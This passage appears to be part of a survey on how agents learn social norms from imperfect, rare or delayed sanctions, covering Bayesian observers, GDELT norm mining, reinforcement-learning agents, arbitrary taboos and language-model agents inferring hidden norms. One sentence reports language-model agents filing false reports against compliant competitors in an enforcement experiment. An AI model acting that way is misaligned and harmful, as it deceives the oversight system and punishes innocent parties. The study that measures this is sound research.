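A quarter is unlikely to be a general limit. The observer knew how often the robot ignored the norm. Such an observer gains some evidence on average from every run unless the robot always ignores the norm, so a longer record should let it cope with more disobedience. A real newcomer would know neither this rate nor r. The search also stopped before it had settled, so some of the failures may have come from the search method rather than the noise.

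The observer often behaved well even when it missed the exact norm. If it followed the rule that came up most often in its search, its precision was at least 77 per cent and its recall at least 88 per cent at every level of disobedience.

### Noisy records

Murali, Patnaik and Cranefield (2020), in *Mining International Political Norms from the GDELT Database*, applied the Bayesian approach to real events from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports. They grouped a year of dealings between governments, from June 2018 to June 2019, into 513,906 sequences, each involving two countries. The candidate norms were 1,640 obligations and prohibitions involving 20 broad types of event, such as consulting, threatening or providing aid. They counted expressions of disapproval, rejections and reductions in relations as sanctions.

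The way Murali and colleagues built the record introduced errors. They linked events that appeared in the same news report, but many BBC reports shared identifiers, and some famous events appeared as background in hundreds of stories. Some of the resulting sequences had as many as 20,000 events, most of them presumably unrelated. After they removed the BBC reports and made separate copies of the most mentioned events, the longest sequence had 161 events. They also had to put events from the same day in random order, so about half of the sanctions that came on the day of the offence would appear before it in the record.

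Unlike the 2016 learner, this one doesn't assume a fixed punishment rate. It uses counts to estimate how often governments comply with each candidate norm and how often a sanction follows a violation, then includes these estimates in the calculation. This let it accept norms with very weak enforcement. In all, 173 candidates had better odds than the hypothesis of no norms, and sanctions followed only 0.4 to 3.2 per cent of violations of the top six.

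The top-ranked norm required both governments to consult each other. They did so in 22.5 per cent of the sequences, and a sanction followed about 1 per cent of the violations. The second-ranked norm required a government to consult any government that had consulted it. Each norm was fulfilled in 115,633 sequences, almost certainly the same ones, so this learner too accepts overlapping rules on the same evidence. A consultation normally involves two governments, so the pattern may reflect how meetings work more than what governments expect of each other.

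To check the result, Murali and colleagues generated 58 artificial datasets from a statistical model that predicts each event from the ones before it. Adding the top norm to the model improved its fit to the real data but not to any of the artificial datasets. The real events therefore contain a regularity that the model missed, but that regularity may not be a norm.

Murali and colleagues acknowledge the difference between normal and normative behaviour, and argue that their norms may be genuine because some violations of each were sanctioned. This is weak evidence when the sanction rate is 1 per cent. Governments often disapprove of each other for other reasons, so some of the nearly 400,000 supposed violations of the duty to consult would be followed by disapproval anyway. To link the sanctions to the norm, the paper would need to show that they were more common after violations than after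 compliance, but it doesn't report how often governments sanctioned those that complied.

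## Sanctions that arrive late

When a sanction comes late, a newcomer who attributes it to the most recent act can both miss the real norm and learn a false one.

Suppose bystanders in the park shout at a tenth of litterers, but always one step late, after the litterer has sat down on a bench. Stray shouts come at 1 per cent of steps. A newcomer who assumes R = 0.1 and F = 0.01 then sees littering draw only the stray shouts and concludes that the park allows it. If more than a third of the people who sit down have just littered, sitting draws shouts about 4 per cent of the time or more, which is above this newcomer's cut-off, so they conclude that the park forbids sitting. If the bystanders had kept quiet, the newcomer would still have missed the litter norm but wouldn't have invented the other one. (This and the other park calculations below are illustrations, not results from the papers.)

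### Matching sanctions with past acts

Cranefield and colleagues assume that sanctions are immediate. They note that without this assumption they would need a more complex likelihood function that accounts for which past violations each sanction might match. They don't write this function out, but it is fairly simple if the newcomer knows how long sanctions usually take.

Let a be the probability that a violation leads to a sanction because of the norm, and g(d) the probability that such a sanction comes d steps after the violation. A stray sanction can come at any step, with probability f. Suppose a visitor litters once, at step t, and the newcomer keeps watching. If there is no norm, every shout at that visitor is a stray. If there is a norm, either all the shouts are strays, or one of them is for the littering and the rest are strays. Adding up these possibilities gives the likelihood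 ratio

1 − aG + (a/f) × [g(s₁ − t) + g(s₂ − t) + …],

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the steps at which somebody shouts, and G is the probability that a sanction for the littering, if one is coming, arrives while the newcomer is still watching. If all sanctions are immediate, this reduces to the earlier ratios, r/f for a shout and (1 − r)/(1 − f) for silence, with r = f + (1 − f)a.

Each shout is stronger evidence when its delay is typical. Silence is weak evidence if the newcomer soon loses sight of the visitor, because G is then small. When the same visitor litters several times, the newcomer has to consider every way of matching the shouts to the violations. Each of k violations may have led to any one of m later shouts or to none, which gives (m + 1)^k combinations, or 125 for three violations and four shouts.

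A fixed delay doesn't make a norm harder to learn if the newcomer knows how long the delay is. If shouts always come five steps late, the newcomer can check for a shout at the fifth step after each act of littering and ignore the other steps.

Unpredictable delays slow learning. At r = 0.1 and f = 0.01, if the shout is equally likely to come at any of five steps, each shout in that period multiplies the odds by only 2.7 instead of 10, and a calibrated newcomer needs to see about 82 violations instead of 32. With ten equally likely steps, each shout multiplies the odds by 1.8, and the newcomer needs to see about 140 violations.

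A newcomer who wrongly expects every shout to be immediate does even worse. When the delays are spread over five steps, counting the step in which the littering happens, only about 2.8 per cent of littering draws an immediate shout. That is below the 4 per cent cut-off, so the newcomer never learns the norm.

The form of a sanction can suggest how far back to look. A shout is probably about something that just happened, while a fine in the post is probably about something days old. The 2016 model loses this information because it uses the same symbol for every sanction. The newcomer could also measure how long sanctions take to arrive for a rule they already know, such as the one about dogs and leads, and expect a similar delay for an unfamiliar rule if the same people enforce both in the same way.

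In *Rational Causal Induction From Events in Time*, Gong, Pacer and colleagues (2025) develop a general Bayesian theory of causal learning from events in time. Their learner models how a cause affects the delay before each effect and the rate at which effects occur, without sorting events into separate trials. They argue that this explains why people prefer causal explanations with short, reliable and predictable delays, and they fit the theory to seven sets of experimental data.

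### How far back to look

The agents that count events before sanctions look back a fixed distance and treat everything within it alike, rather than using a distribution of delays. *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* limits both how many time steps the agent remembers (the *history length*) and how many events before a sanction it examines (the *window size*). In one of its examples, an agent eats, litters and moves, and the sanction comes at the next step. A window of one event would contain only the harmless move, while a window of three would contain the littering but also the eating.

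Gong and colleagues describe the same dilemma in medicine. A researcher may check for a vaccine's effect before it has appeared, or wait so long that other influences, such as the infection running its course, affect the result, so the conclusion can depend on the time window the researcher chooses.

The table shows both problems in the park, under two assumptions. A pending shout has a one in five chance of arriving at each step, so the average delay is five steps. Visitors check their phones, which nobody minds, in 10 per cent of steps.

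| Window, in steps | Shouts for littering that come soon enough | Windows that include checking a phone | Subsequences of a window of distinct events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 1 |
| 3 | 49% | 27% | 7 |
| 5 | 67% | 41% | 31 |
| 7 | 79% | 52% | 127 |
| 10 | 89% | 65% | 1,023 |

If a newcomer waits only three steps after each act of littering, it misses shouts that come later, and a punishment rate of 10 per cent looks like about 5 per cent. The counting agent starts from the shout and looks backwards, so a late shout gives it an episode without the offence, just as a mistaken shout would. With a window of three steps, littering appears in only 49 per cent of its episodes, below a threshold of 50 per cent, even if bystanders shout only at litterers.

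A long window also includes acts that preceded a sanction but did not cause it. Phone checking passes a threshold of 50 once the window reaches seven steps, so only windows of four, five or six steps include littering and exclude phone checking. If visitors checked their phones in 20 per cent of steps, phone checking would appear about as often as littering in windows of any length, and no window length would separate the two.

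The last column counts the acts and series of acts that could explain a sanction. A window of w distinct events has 2^w − 1 of them, because each event can be included or left out and at least one must be included. *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* limits the work by extending only series that have already passed the threshold. In its example with ten episodes, two of the three acts pass, so the agent checks four pairs and then just two series of three. A longer window lets more acts pass, so this method saves less work as the number of possible explanations grows.

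With more candidates, it is also more likely that one will match the sanctions by chance. A Bayesian newcomer who divides the same prior belief among 1,023 candidates instead of 7 needs stronger evidence for any one of them. At r = 0.1 and f = 0.01, this requires about 35 more violations, even when sanctions are immediate.

### Comparing sanctioned and ordinary moments

Checking a phone appears in 41 per cent of the five-step windows before shouts and in 41 per cent of those at other times. An agent that compared the two figures would see that checking a phone is unrelated to the shouting. The published agents don't make this comparison when they look for prohibitions.

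The comparison takes a lot of data. Suppose that littering also occurs in 10 per cent of steps, and that half of the shouts are for littering. With a window of five steps, littering appears in about 61 per cent of the windows before shouts and 41 per cent of the others. A calibrated newcomer needs about 58 shouts to tell these rates apart with 1 per cent errors. About 29 of those shouts are for littering, which at r = 0.1 corresponds to about 290 acts of littering. With a window of one step, the newcomer needs about 125 shouts, because most of the shouts for littering come too late. With a window of 20 steps, the newcomer needs about 230, because littering appears in 88 per cent of ordinary windows.

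This method rules out only acts unrelated to the offence. Eating would still look suspicious because it tends to come before littering, so the newcomer would still have to check the visitors who ate and used the bin. A longer window adds more such acts, including whatever litterers tend to do after littering.

### Window size and memory in the restaurant

The simulated restaurant, where agents had to work out that customers should tip, provides some evidence that larger windows help agents identify a norm. An agent made 20 attempts to infer the norm at each window size. With a window of one event, tipping was the only candidate in 5 per cent of attempts, one of several in 65 per cent and not a candidate in 30 per cent. It was the only candidate in 30 per cent of attempts with a window of two, 55 per cent with three and 85 per cent with five. The average number of candidates fell from about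 four to one as the window grew.

Here a longer window produced fewer false candidates, the opposite of what the park table suggests. This is probably because customers follow a script of arriving, ordering, eating, paying and leaving. At most five different events can come before a sanction, so a long window picks up nothing irrelevant. A window of ten did no better than a window of five. The waiter's sanction also comes soon after the customer leaves, so the experiment shows how much context an agent needs to notice a missing tip but provides little evidence about how it copes with delay.

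In the same restaurant, an agent with an adjustable memory lengthened it by five steps whenever it failed to find the norm and shortened it after a success. The memory started at 25 steps and had reached 40 when the agent found the norm at iteration 75. The agent lost the norm when its memory shrank to 35 steps and didn't find it again until iteration 250, with a memory of 50 steps. It kept the norm at 45 steps but lost it at 40, which had been enough the first time. How much memory the agent needed seems to have depended on which events it had seen recently.

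An agent's memory also limits the delays it can handle. The first experiment in *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* used a memory of 20 steps and a window of three. With the delays in the park table, about half of the shouts would come too late for that window. If a sanction came more than 20 steps late, the offence would no longer be in the agent's memory.

### Delayed rewards in reinforcement learning

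Reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards and penalties, face a similar problem when feedback on their own actions is late. In *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sintes, Bušić and Zhu (2026) tested this with two agents that had to pass through a gap in a wall and reach their targets. The agents lost 1 point at each step and gained 10 when both had arrived. They learned by Q-learning, which estimates how good each action is in each situation and adjusts the estimate after every reward.

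Sintes and colleagues delayed each reward by a fixed number of steps and compared three ways of handling the delay. The simplest agents credited a late reward to whatever they had most recently observed and done. They also never received the last few rewards of each run, including the one for reaching the targets, because the run ended first. Their performance fell sharply. A second version collected the leftover rewards but still credited them to the wrong actions. The third held each action in a buffer until its own reward arrived, and learned as well as agents whose rewards were immediate. The buffer needs memory in proportion to the delay.

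The result agrees with the calculation for the park, where a fixed and known delay does no harm. The lost final rewards are like the shouts a newcomer misses by losing sight of a litterer too soon. But these agents learned from their own rewards, not from watching others being punished, and every action had a reward that came on schedule. A buffer of fixed length wouldn't match shouts to the right acts if the delay varied.

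### How people link acts with late consequences

*Assessing Evidence for a Common Function of Delay in Causal Learning* reports that people judged a cause to be weaker when its effect took longer to follow. In a second task, where people had to attribute an outcome to its cause, they answered more slowly when the delay between the two was longer. They were also less accurate with longer delays, even after the analysis allowed for response times.

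Delays of hours may interfere less with learning when there is only one possible cause to consider. Zhang and Rottman (2023), in *Causal learning with delays up to 21 hours*, asked people to imagine taking a medicine that might affect their arthritis pain. Once a day for 16 days, participants saw on their phones whether they had taken it. They found out whether they were in pain either immediately or about 3, 9 or 21 hours later. For some participants, pain followed on six of the eight days with the medicine and two of the eight days without it. For the others, the pattern was reversed. The analysis covered 200 people.

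Longer delays slowed learning, but after 16 days all four groups had learned the relation about equally well. The task was easier than learning a norm would be, because each day had only one possible cause and one possible effect, and participants had to confirm what they had seen and make up a story to help them remember it. The study therefore mainly tested memory and gave participants little opportunity to blame the wrong act.

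Zhang and Rottman describe earlier experiments in which delays of more than four seconds weakened people's judgements that an action had caused an outcome. In later work, people who expected a long delay gave higher ratings to a cause with a long delay than to one with a short delay. A newcomer who knows that fines take weeks might therefore connect a fine with the right act more easily than one who expects an immediate response.

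### Delay combined with rare or mistaken sanctions

None of the studies described here tests whether a learner can identify a norm when sanctions are both late and rare, or when late sanctions are mixed with mistaken ones and several acts could be to blame. Zhang and Rottman's study comes closest. When the medicine was associated with pain, pain occurred on three quarters of the days with the medicine and a quarter of the days without it. If the pain were a sanction for taking the medicine, r would be 0.75 and f 0.25, so enforcement would be frequent. Participants also had only one cause to consider.

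The table uses the likelihood for delayed sanctions to estimate how many violations a calibrated newcomer needs to see before accepting a real norm. The newcomer starts from even odds, with 1 per cent errors each way. In both cases, the norm leads to sanctions for the same share of violations.

| r | f at each step | Immediate sanctions | Delay equally likely to be any of five lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
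| 0.1 | 0.000001 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 32 | 82 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 111 | 350 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 220 | 920 |

If stray shouts hardly ever happen, delay doesn't matter, because any shout at a litterer must be for the littering. When stray shouts are more common, delay matters because the newcomer has to watch for longer after each violation and so hears more of them. Unpredictable delay multiplies the number of violations needed by about 2.6 in the second row and 4 in the last. Rarer enforcement also increases the effect of delay, as the third row shows.

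Stating when the offence happened would remove the extra difficulty caused by the delay. A late speeding ticket that gives the time of the offence is as informative as an immediate one, provided the newcomer can read it and still remembers what the driver was doing.

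## Reinforcement-learning agents and the frequency of enforcement

So far, the newcomer has mostly watched bystanders sanction other people, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent usually learns from what happens to itself. It encounters a norm as a penalty that follows some of its actions, and it adds that penalty to its other penalties and rewards.

In some designs, the program supplies the penalty. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), for example, scores each step 0 if the agent complies with a given norm and −1 if it doesn't. When other agents punish violations, they do so only some of the time, and the agent learns the average penalty.

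That average shows whether a violation pays, not whether a norm exists. If a shout is five times as bad as the walk to the bin, as in the earlier example, and f = 0.02, littering pays unless r is above 0.22. Below that, even an agent that learns perfectly will litter just as it would in a park with no litter norm. (This and the other park calculations below are illustrations, not results from the papers.)

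Even when r is above 0.22, the agent learns slowly, because it has to average over many unpunished violations. At r = 0.3, it would have to litter about 180 times to be 99 per cent sure that littering leaves it worse off. A calibrated learner that watched other people would need to see about 8 acts of littering to establish that the norm exists. At r = 0.5, the agent would have to litter about 17 times, and the observer would need to see about 4 acts.

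### A classifier trained on everyone's sanctions

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built agents that also learn what their group disapproves of. The agents live in a grid world and can zap each other with a short-range beam. They learn as follows:

1. Whenever one agent is close enough to zap another, the program records what the first agent saw and whether it then fired.
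2. Every agent receives the whole record, including events it didn't witness. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to a database of honking that every car on the road could read.
3. Each agent uses the record to train its own classifier, a neural network that looks at a single image and predicts whether the group would zap the agent in it.
4. An agent earns a bonus for zapping someone if its classifier puts the chance of a zap at one half or more. Otherwise it pays a penalty for zapping, normally twice the size of the bonus. It gets nothing for holding its fire.
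5. The agent learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward, which includes food, the harm from other agents' zaps, and these bonuses and penalties.

The record counts every missed opportunity to zap as approval, so even strict enforcement can look rare. If an agent stands near an offender for nine steps and zaps it on the tenth, the record contains nine approvals and one disapproval.

This could have prevented the classifier from detecting norms. The paper's main formula gives every event the same weight, so the classifier would learn how often each kind of behaviour is zapped. In the park, it would give litterers a score of 10 per cent, far below the 50 per cent needed for a bonus. But according to the appendix, the program averages the punished and unpunished events separately, so both groups count equally. Litterers receive 56 per cent of the shouts in the park and make up 19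 per cent of the visitors who aren't shouted at. Their score is therefore 56/(56 + 19), or about 75 per cent, while visitors who don't litter get 35 per cent.

With this weighting, a score above one half means only that an act draws more sanctions than average. The classifier can therefore detect a weakly enforced norm, but it can also label a chance difference as a norm. Even if nobody in the park objected to anything, some harmless act would probably draw slightly more stray shouts than the others.

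### Which norms the groups learned

Vinitsky and colleagues tested their agents in two games. In the first, 16 agents eat red, green and blue berries and can replant them in another colour. Berries grow faster when there are more of the same colour, so the group does best by planting only one colour. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and the other half get twice as much from green. In the second, agents have to clean up one of two kinds of pollution for apples to grow, and they do better if they all choose the same kind.

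In each game, the agents have to agree on a colour or a kind of pollution, and they have to stop each other from eating without doing any of the work. Each agent takes on the colour of its latest work and may turn grey after eating, so a single image is enough to see what it has been doing and recognise offenders.

The comparison agents used the same reinforcement-learning algorithm, A3C, but without the classifier's influence on their rewards. Over 20 runs of the berry game and 10 of the pollution game, groups with the classifier coordinated better and earned more on average. In the berry game, the most common colour made up more than half of the berries on average. Groups with the classifier zapped about as often as the others in the berry game and more often in the pollution game, so the gain came from whom they zapped.

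Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent prefers. If agents happen to plant blue early and zap those who don't plant, the classifiers learn to label planting blue as approved, and the agents then enforce it. A berry in an all-red field is worth 1.5 points on average across the group, and a berry in an all-blue field is worth 1. One run of the berry game ended with no useful norm, because the agents went back to eating without planting.

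Learning also broke down when the classifiers kept training. Normally the program stops their training after 50 million steps in the pollution game and 100 million in the berry game. Without this freeze, the pollution groups' earnings rose sharply and then fell. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the classifiers may have forgotten how the group treated offenders once few offenders were left to observe. They also suggest that agents may instead have kept zapping cooperative neighbours at random, which taught the classifiers to label cooperation as disapproved.

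The equal weighting makes the second explanation plausible. With the park's rates of r = 0.1 and f = 0.02, compliant visitors score 35 per cent when a fifth of visitors litter and 45 per cent when a twentieth do. When nobody litters, they score 50 per cent, and at that score an agent would earn a bonus for punishing a compliant visitor.

### Learners that also punish

In earlier sections, the newcomer's mistakes did not affect other people's sanctions. Here, an agent that misidentifies the norm starts to punish the wrong acts, and other learners take those punishments as evidence of the norm. Vinitsky and colleagues describe a bandwagon effect, in which groups magnify weak patterns in initially random sanctions.

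Suppose 2 per cent of people who eat in the park and use the bin draw stray shouts, and 10 per cent would be shouted at if every bystander believed eating was banned. If a share b of bystanders believe in the ban, the rate is 2 + 8b per cent. A newcomer who assumes a punishment rate of 0.1 and a false-sanction rate of 0.02 accepts the ban when the rate is above about 5 per cent, so the tipping point is b = 0.38. Below that point, newcomers reject the ban, and belief in it fades as they replace older visitors. Above it, newcomers accept the ban and start shouting at eaters, which strengthens the evidence for the next arrivals. Eventually everyone enforces the ban, making it a real norm.

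A real norm can disappear in the same way. If only a third of the bystanders know about the litter norm, littering draws shouts less than 5 per cent of the time. Newcomers conclude that littering is allowed, so they don't shout at litterers either.

Agents may also punish the innocent on purpose. In experiments reported in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026), language-model agents that knew the norms filed false reports against competitors. In two of three environments, the reporting system removed compliant agents nearly as fast as violators, so someone who watched only those removals would learn very little about the norms.

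### Arbitrary rules as evidence of enforcement

If people rarely break an important rule, a newcomer has few chances to see whether anyone enforces it. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, argue that groups can provide more chances by also enforcing rules that don't matter. They call a rule silly if following it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else. Their example comes from the Awá people of Brazil, whose men use only dark feathers on their arrows. The others mock the one man who uses bright ones, although his choice of feathers does them no harm. (Tests of language models also use arbitrary norms, but for another reason. In *Reading the Room* (2026), they ensure that a model can't know the rules from its training data.)

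Their simulation has groups of 100 agents, who know all the rules but not how many members enforce them. Some agents punish every violation and the rest never punish. In each round, the agents meet in pairs. One agent in each pair is the possible victim of an outsider, who obeys the rule only if the other agent is a punisher. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 point when the outsider obeys and loses 1 when he doesn't. If the rule is silly, the victim neither gains nor loses points. Punishers lose a small amount for showing that they are punishers. Any agent can leave the group for good and receive 0 points, so apart from that small loss, staying is worthwhile only if more than half of the members are punishers.

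Silly interactions are added to the important ones. If nine interactions in ten are silly, an agent sees ten bystanders for every important interaction. The agent needs about 57 observations to tell a group with 60 per cent punishers from one with 40 per cent, with 1 per cent errors. Only about 6 of those 57 interactions are important, so the agent risks losing a point as a victim in about 6 interactions, instead of in all 57 as it would without silly rules.

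Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated 1,000 groups at each setting. In one test, 60 per cent of the agents were punishers, but the agents started out very unsure of this. When signalling reduced payoffs only slightly, about three quarters of the groups in which 90 per cent of interactions involved silly rules survived for 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members left. Surviving groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before stabilising. In another test, only 40 per cent of the agents were punishers, so agents were better off leaving, and groups with many silly rules broke up much sooner.

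When agents already had a good idea of how many punishers there were, silly rules only made them lose points. At a loss of 0.02 points per signal, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly, while those with the fewest kept their size. When 90 per cent of interactions are silly, a punisher signals ten times per important interaction and loses 0.2 points. That equals a victim's average gain from an important interaction when 60 per cent of bystanders are punishers.

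These agents have to learn only whether the group enforces its rules, not what the rules are. The simulation assumes, without testing it, that punishers enforce every rule, so an agent who sees someone enforce a silly rule knows that this person would also enforce an important one.

### Arbitrary rules as practice for punishers

In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied agents that have to learn both to comply and to punish. A longer version appeared as *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022). The agents search a grid world for 24 kinds of berry, each worth 4 points. One kind is poisonous. A hundred steps after eating it, an agent starts to get only 1 point from each berry, and the delay makes it hard to learn which berry caused the drop.

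Köster and colleagues compared a condition with no rules, one in which the poisonous berry was taboo, and one in which a harmless berry was taboo as well. When an agent ate a taboo berry, the others saw it change colour, but it couldn't see the change itself. An agent that fired the punishing beam at another lost 20 points, and the target lost 35. If the target had broken a taboo, the shooter also received 35 points, for a net gain of 15. A berry is worth 4 points, so if no other berry is nearby, an agent gains on average by eating the harmless taboo berry whenever the chance of punishment is below about 11 per cent.

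Each population had 12 agents, 8 of which played in each episode. Agents without rules never learned to avoid the poisonous berry, but agents with a taboo on it did, and they learned faster when the harmless berry was also taboo. Later in training, agents with two taboos ate fewer taboo berries in total than agents with one.

According to Köster and colleagues, the extra taboo helped because it gave the agents more practice at punishing. Chasing and hitting an offender takes the same skill whichever berry it ate, whereas complying requires an agent to recognise each taboo berry. As agents got better at punishing, they also punished violations of the important rule more often, and other agents learned to comply.

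Enforcing the extra taboo meant punishing agents for eating a harmless berry, which prevented no poisoning. Every correct punishment reduced the group's total score by 20 points, the value of five healthy berries, and every mistaken one reduced it by 55. Even so, groups with the extra taboo earned significantly more in three of ten training periods, all in the middle of training, and two of these differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. By the end, these groups had no clear advantage in earnings.

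The extra taboo also seemed to make punishment more accurate. All populations soon learned to stop punishing innocent agents. Some of those with only the important rule later started again, but none of those with both rules did. Köster and colleagues suggest that the extra practice may have made accurate punishment more stable, but leave the cause to future work.

The benefit tended to be larger with more players, more kinds of berry or a longer delay before the poison took effect, but not consistently. Of the group sizes tested, from 6 to 10 players, it was largest with 8.

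### How enforcement varied between groups

None of these experiments sets the punishment rate or the false-sanction rate at several fixed levels, so they don't show at which rates learning fails. The agents' skill determines both rates, which change during training. Köster and colleagues note that trial-and-error learning is slow and difficult when violations often go unpunished or the punishment comes late.

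They also compared populations that happened to punish more with those that punished less. Among the 15 populations with only the important rule, those that punished more in the first 200 million steps spent less time poisoned in the next 200 million, with a correlation of −0.79. With both rules the correlation was −0.39, which could easily be due to chance. It may have been weaker because all of those populations punished a lot early on.

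More punishment may not have caused the better learning, since populations that learn quickly may both punish and avoid the poisonous berry sooner. To check, Köster and colleagues took agents out of training and put each one in an empty room with one berry or one marked agent. Populations whose agents were quicker to punish early in training were later slower to eat the poisonous berry, with a correlation of −0.86 under the important rule alone. Testing agents alone measured what each had learned, without interference from others during the test, but it still compared populations that differed by chance. An experimenter could settle the question by making the beam fail at random in some populations.

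Vinitsky and colleagues ran one version of the pollution game in which each classifier learned only from sanctions that its own agent had witnessed. These groups earned more than groups without the classifier's influence, but less than groups with the full public record. Vinitsky and colleagues attribute the shortfall to having far fewer examples, which may have made the norms noisier and harder to learn.

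### When one rule is evidence for another

Arbitrary rules give a newcomer more sanctions to observe, but they don't by themselves change r or f for the important rule. Suppose the park also forbids hats. If different people enforce the two rules for unrelated reasons, a thousand shouts at people in hats provide no evidence about the rule against littering.

If bystanders enforce either both rules or neither, and at the same rates, violations of the two rules are equally informative. At r = 0.1 and f = 0.01, a calibrated newcomer needs about 32 violations in all. If people wear hats ten times as often as they litter, only about 3 of the 32 need to be littering.

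A weaker connection helps much less. Suppose half of all parks have a litter norm, but 70 per cent of parks with a hat rule have one. Shouts at hat wearers can then raise the newcomer's confidence in a litter norm from 50 to at most 70 per cent, however many it hears. At the same rates, about 6 acts of littering would provide as much evidence on average.

Like the rule about dogs and leads, the hat rule can help a newcomer estimate r if people enforce it about as often as the litter rule. In the earlier example of 100 litterers and 10 shouts, knowing r from the start helped about as much as observing 18 more acts of littering. The benefit is much greater for a newcomer who arrives believing that r is 0.98, because seeing hats go unpunished may correct that belief before it leads the newcomer to rule out a litter norm.

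Newcomers can't safely assume that the connection they know from home holds elsewhere. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* notes that informal rules for enforcing norms vary substantially between societies. The simulations avoid this difficulty because the same people enforce every rule in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulation, and both taboos produce the same mark and the same reward for punishers in Köster and colleagues' simulation.

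Extra rules can also make the important one harder to find. If people in hats get shouted at too, littering comes before a smaller share of all shouts. For the agents that count events before sanctions, that share may fall below the threshold.

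## Language-model agents that infer a hidden norm from sanctions

A language model can put a rule into words after seeing a handful of events, whereas the reinforcement-learning agents needed millions of steps. Two studies from 2026 test whether models can use this ability to infer a norm that nobody has told them. In both, every violation by the newcomer draws a sanction and nothing else does, so r = 1 and f = 0. The studies therefore measure how well models learn under perfect enforcement, and any conclusion about faulty enforcement extrapolates from their results.

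### Two hundred steps in a café

NormGym, the simulated community that Li and colleagues built, has 50 arbitrary norms. Twelve restrict access (everyone must leave through the left door), 11 set a procedure (move only on even-numbered turns), 16 specify the shape of a queue, and 11 allocate shared space (people in orange shirts leave by the left door and people in green by the bottom one).

The model spends 200 steps in a café with between five and nine scripted agents, at least one of which ignores the norm. Anyone who breaks the norm gets a red cross for one step and loses 20 points, twice the reward for an errand. At every step the model writes down its best guess at the norm and how confident it is. It then uses its last guess, which it can no longer revise, in three test episodes in the café and three in an unfamiliar setting, such as a bank or a library.

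The table gives the results as percentages. Joint success means completing both errands without a violation.

| | Joint success, café | Joint success, unfamiliar layout | Errands completed, café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3 | 51.3 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0 | 40.7 | 86.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0 | 16.7 | 90.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7 | 88.7 | 99.7 |
| Best person on each norm | 88.0 | 88.0 | 100.0 |

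Four smaller open models had joint success of at most 3.3 per cent in the café. Among the strong models, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 67 per cent of the queueing episodes and GPT-5.6 Sol in only 21 per cent, but GPT-5.6 Sol did better on norms about allocation.

GPT-5.6 Sol's score more than doubled when it was told the norm, so its failures came mainly from not knowing the norm rather than from deciding that a violation was worth the penalty.

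The human figure is probably higher than an average person's score, because the table uses the best result for each norm. Fifty people tried two norms each from a set of 25, so about four people attempted each one. Li and colleagues included people only to check that the tasks could be solved.

### What changes a model's guess

Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol score how close each guess came to the true norm. Human raters agreed with 70 per cent of a sample of these scores and disagreed with 14 per cent. The stronger models' guesses improved quickly over the first 50 steps, then levelled off while many were still wrong. A lack of evidence doesn't explain this, because the models kept breaking the norm and receiving penalties.

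A model's guesses about the norm improved most after it was penalized itself, less after it saw another agent sanctioned, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within a distance of six from someone in another social group. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents made 173 such moves without a single cross. The model revised its belief only at step 96, when it received a penalty itself.

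A learner that knew r was 1 would have dropped the belief after the first of those moves. The prompt explains that a cross marks a violation but doesn't say that every violation gets a cross, so the model may have allowed for missed ones. This is a poor excuse for 173 of them. If the model assumed that one violation in ten draws a cross, and that crosses are never mistaken, the 173 moves should have divided its odds by about 80 million. Even if it assumed one in fifty, they should have divided its odds by 33. (These and the other calculations below are illustrations, not results from the papers.)

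The prompt may explain part of the difference between a model's own penalties and everyone else's, because it gives the model a much better record of its own. The text states when the model has a cross, and the model's memory covers the last ten steps plus up to five of its older penalties. A cross on somebody else appears only in the picture, for one step, and enters the memory only if the model mentions it in its reasoning. Logging everyone's crosses in the same way would test this explanation. The human participants used the same interface and reported relying mainly on watching others, or on both kinds of evidence.

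Training did little to change this in a small model. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B to choose permitted actions and to judge whether other agents' moves broke the norm. Joint success on norms it hadn't trained on rose from 0 to 13.7 per cent. Its guesses about the norm still barely changed as it watched other agents, although training on judgement alone had raised its accuracy at spotting violations in a given record from 53 to 80 per cent.

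### Copying habits that nobody enforces

*Reading the Room* moves the problem from a café to a written discussion. The newcomer, a small language model (Gemma 3 4B), answers difficult multiple-choice questions and can improve its answers by reading those of two other models. The other models share their answers only if the newcomer's latest message follows the group's norm, and otherwise refuse without giving a reason. The 48 norms include adding a lightning emoji, starting with the invented word "gramblix", writing "drendal" in place of "and", and staying under 30 words.

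The two established members always comply, so the newcomer never sees anyone else sanctioned. It can learn only from their messages and from the refusals it receives. It mostly watches at first, then takes part more and more over 50 questions.

Newcomers that had only a memory of earlier discussions rarely followed the norm, even when they ran on a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet. The researchers then added a second model to edit the newcomer's messages before it sent them, and tried four kinds of editor:

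- one makes the message resemble the members' past messages;
- one first writes down a rule that fits those messages, then applies it;
- one looks for the rule by comparing members' messages with newcomer messages that met a refusal;
- one estimates what each member believes the norm to be.

The first kind did best, following the norm 61 per cent of the time on average. It does not use refusals, so its success is weak evidence about learning from sanctions. The scores also depend on both finding the rule and carrying it out. Newcomers included a required check mark 79 per cent of the time, but met a requirement to use the word "true" exactly twice only 6 per cent of the time. That requirement could be difficult to meet even for a model that knew it.

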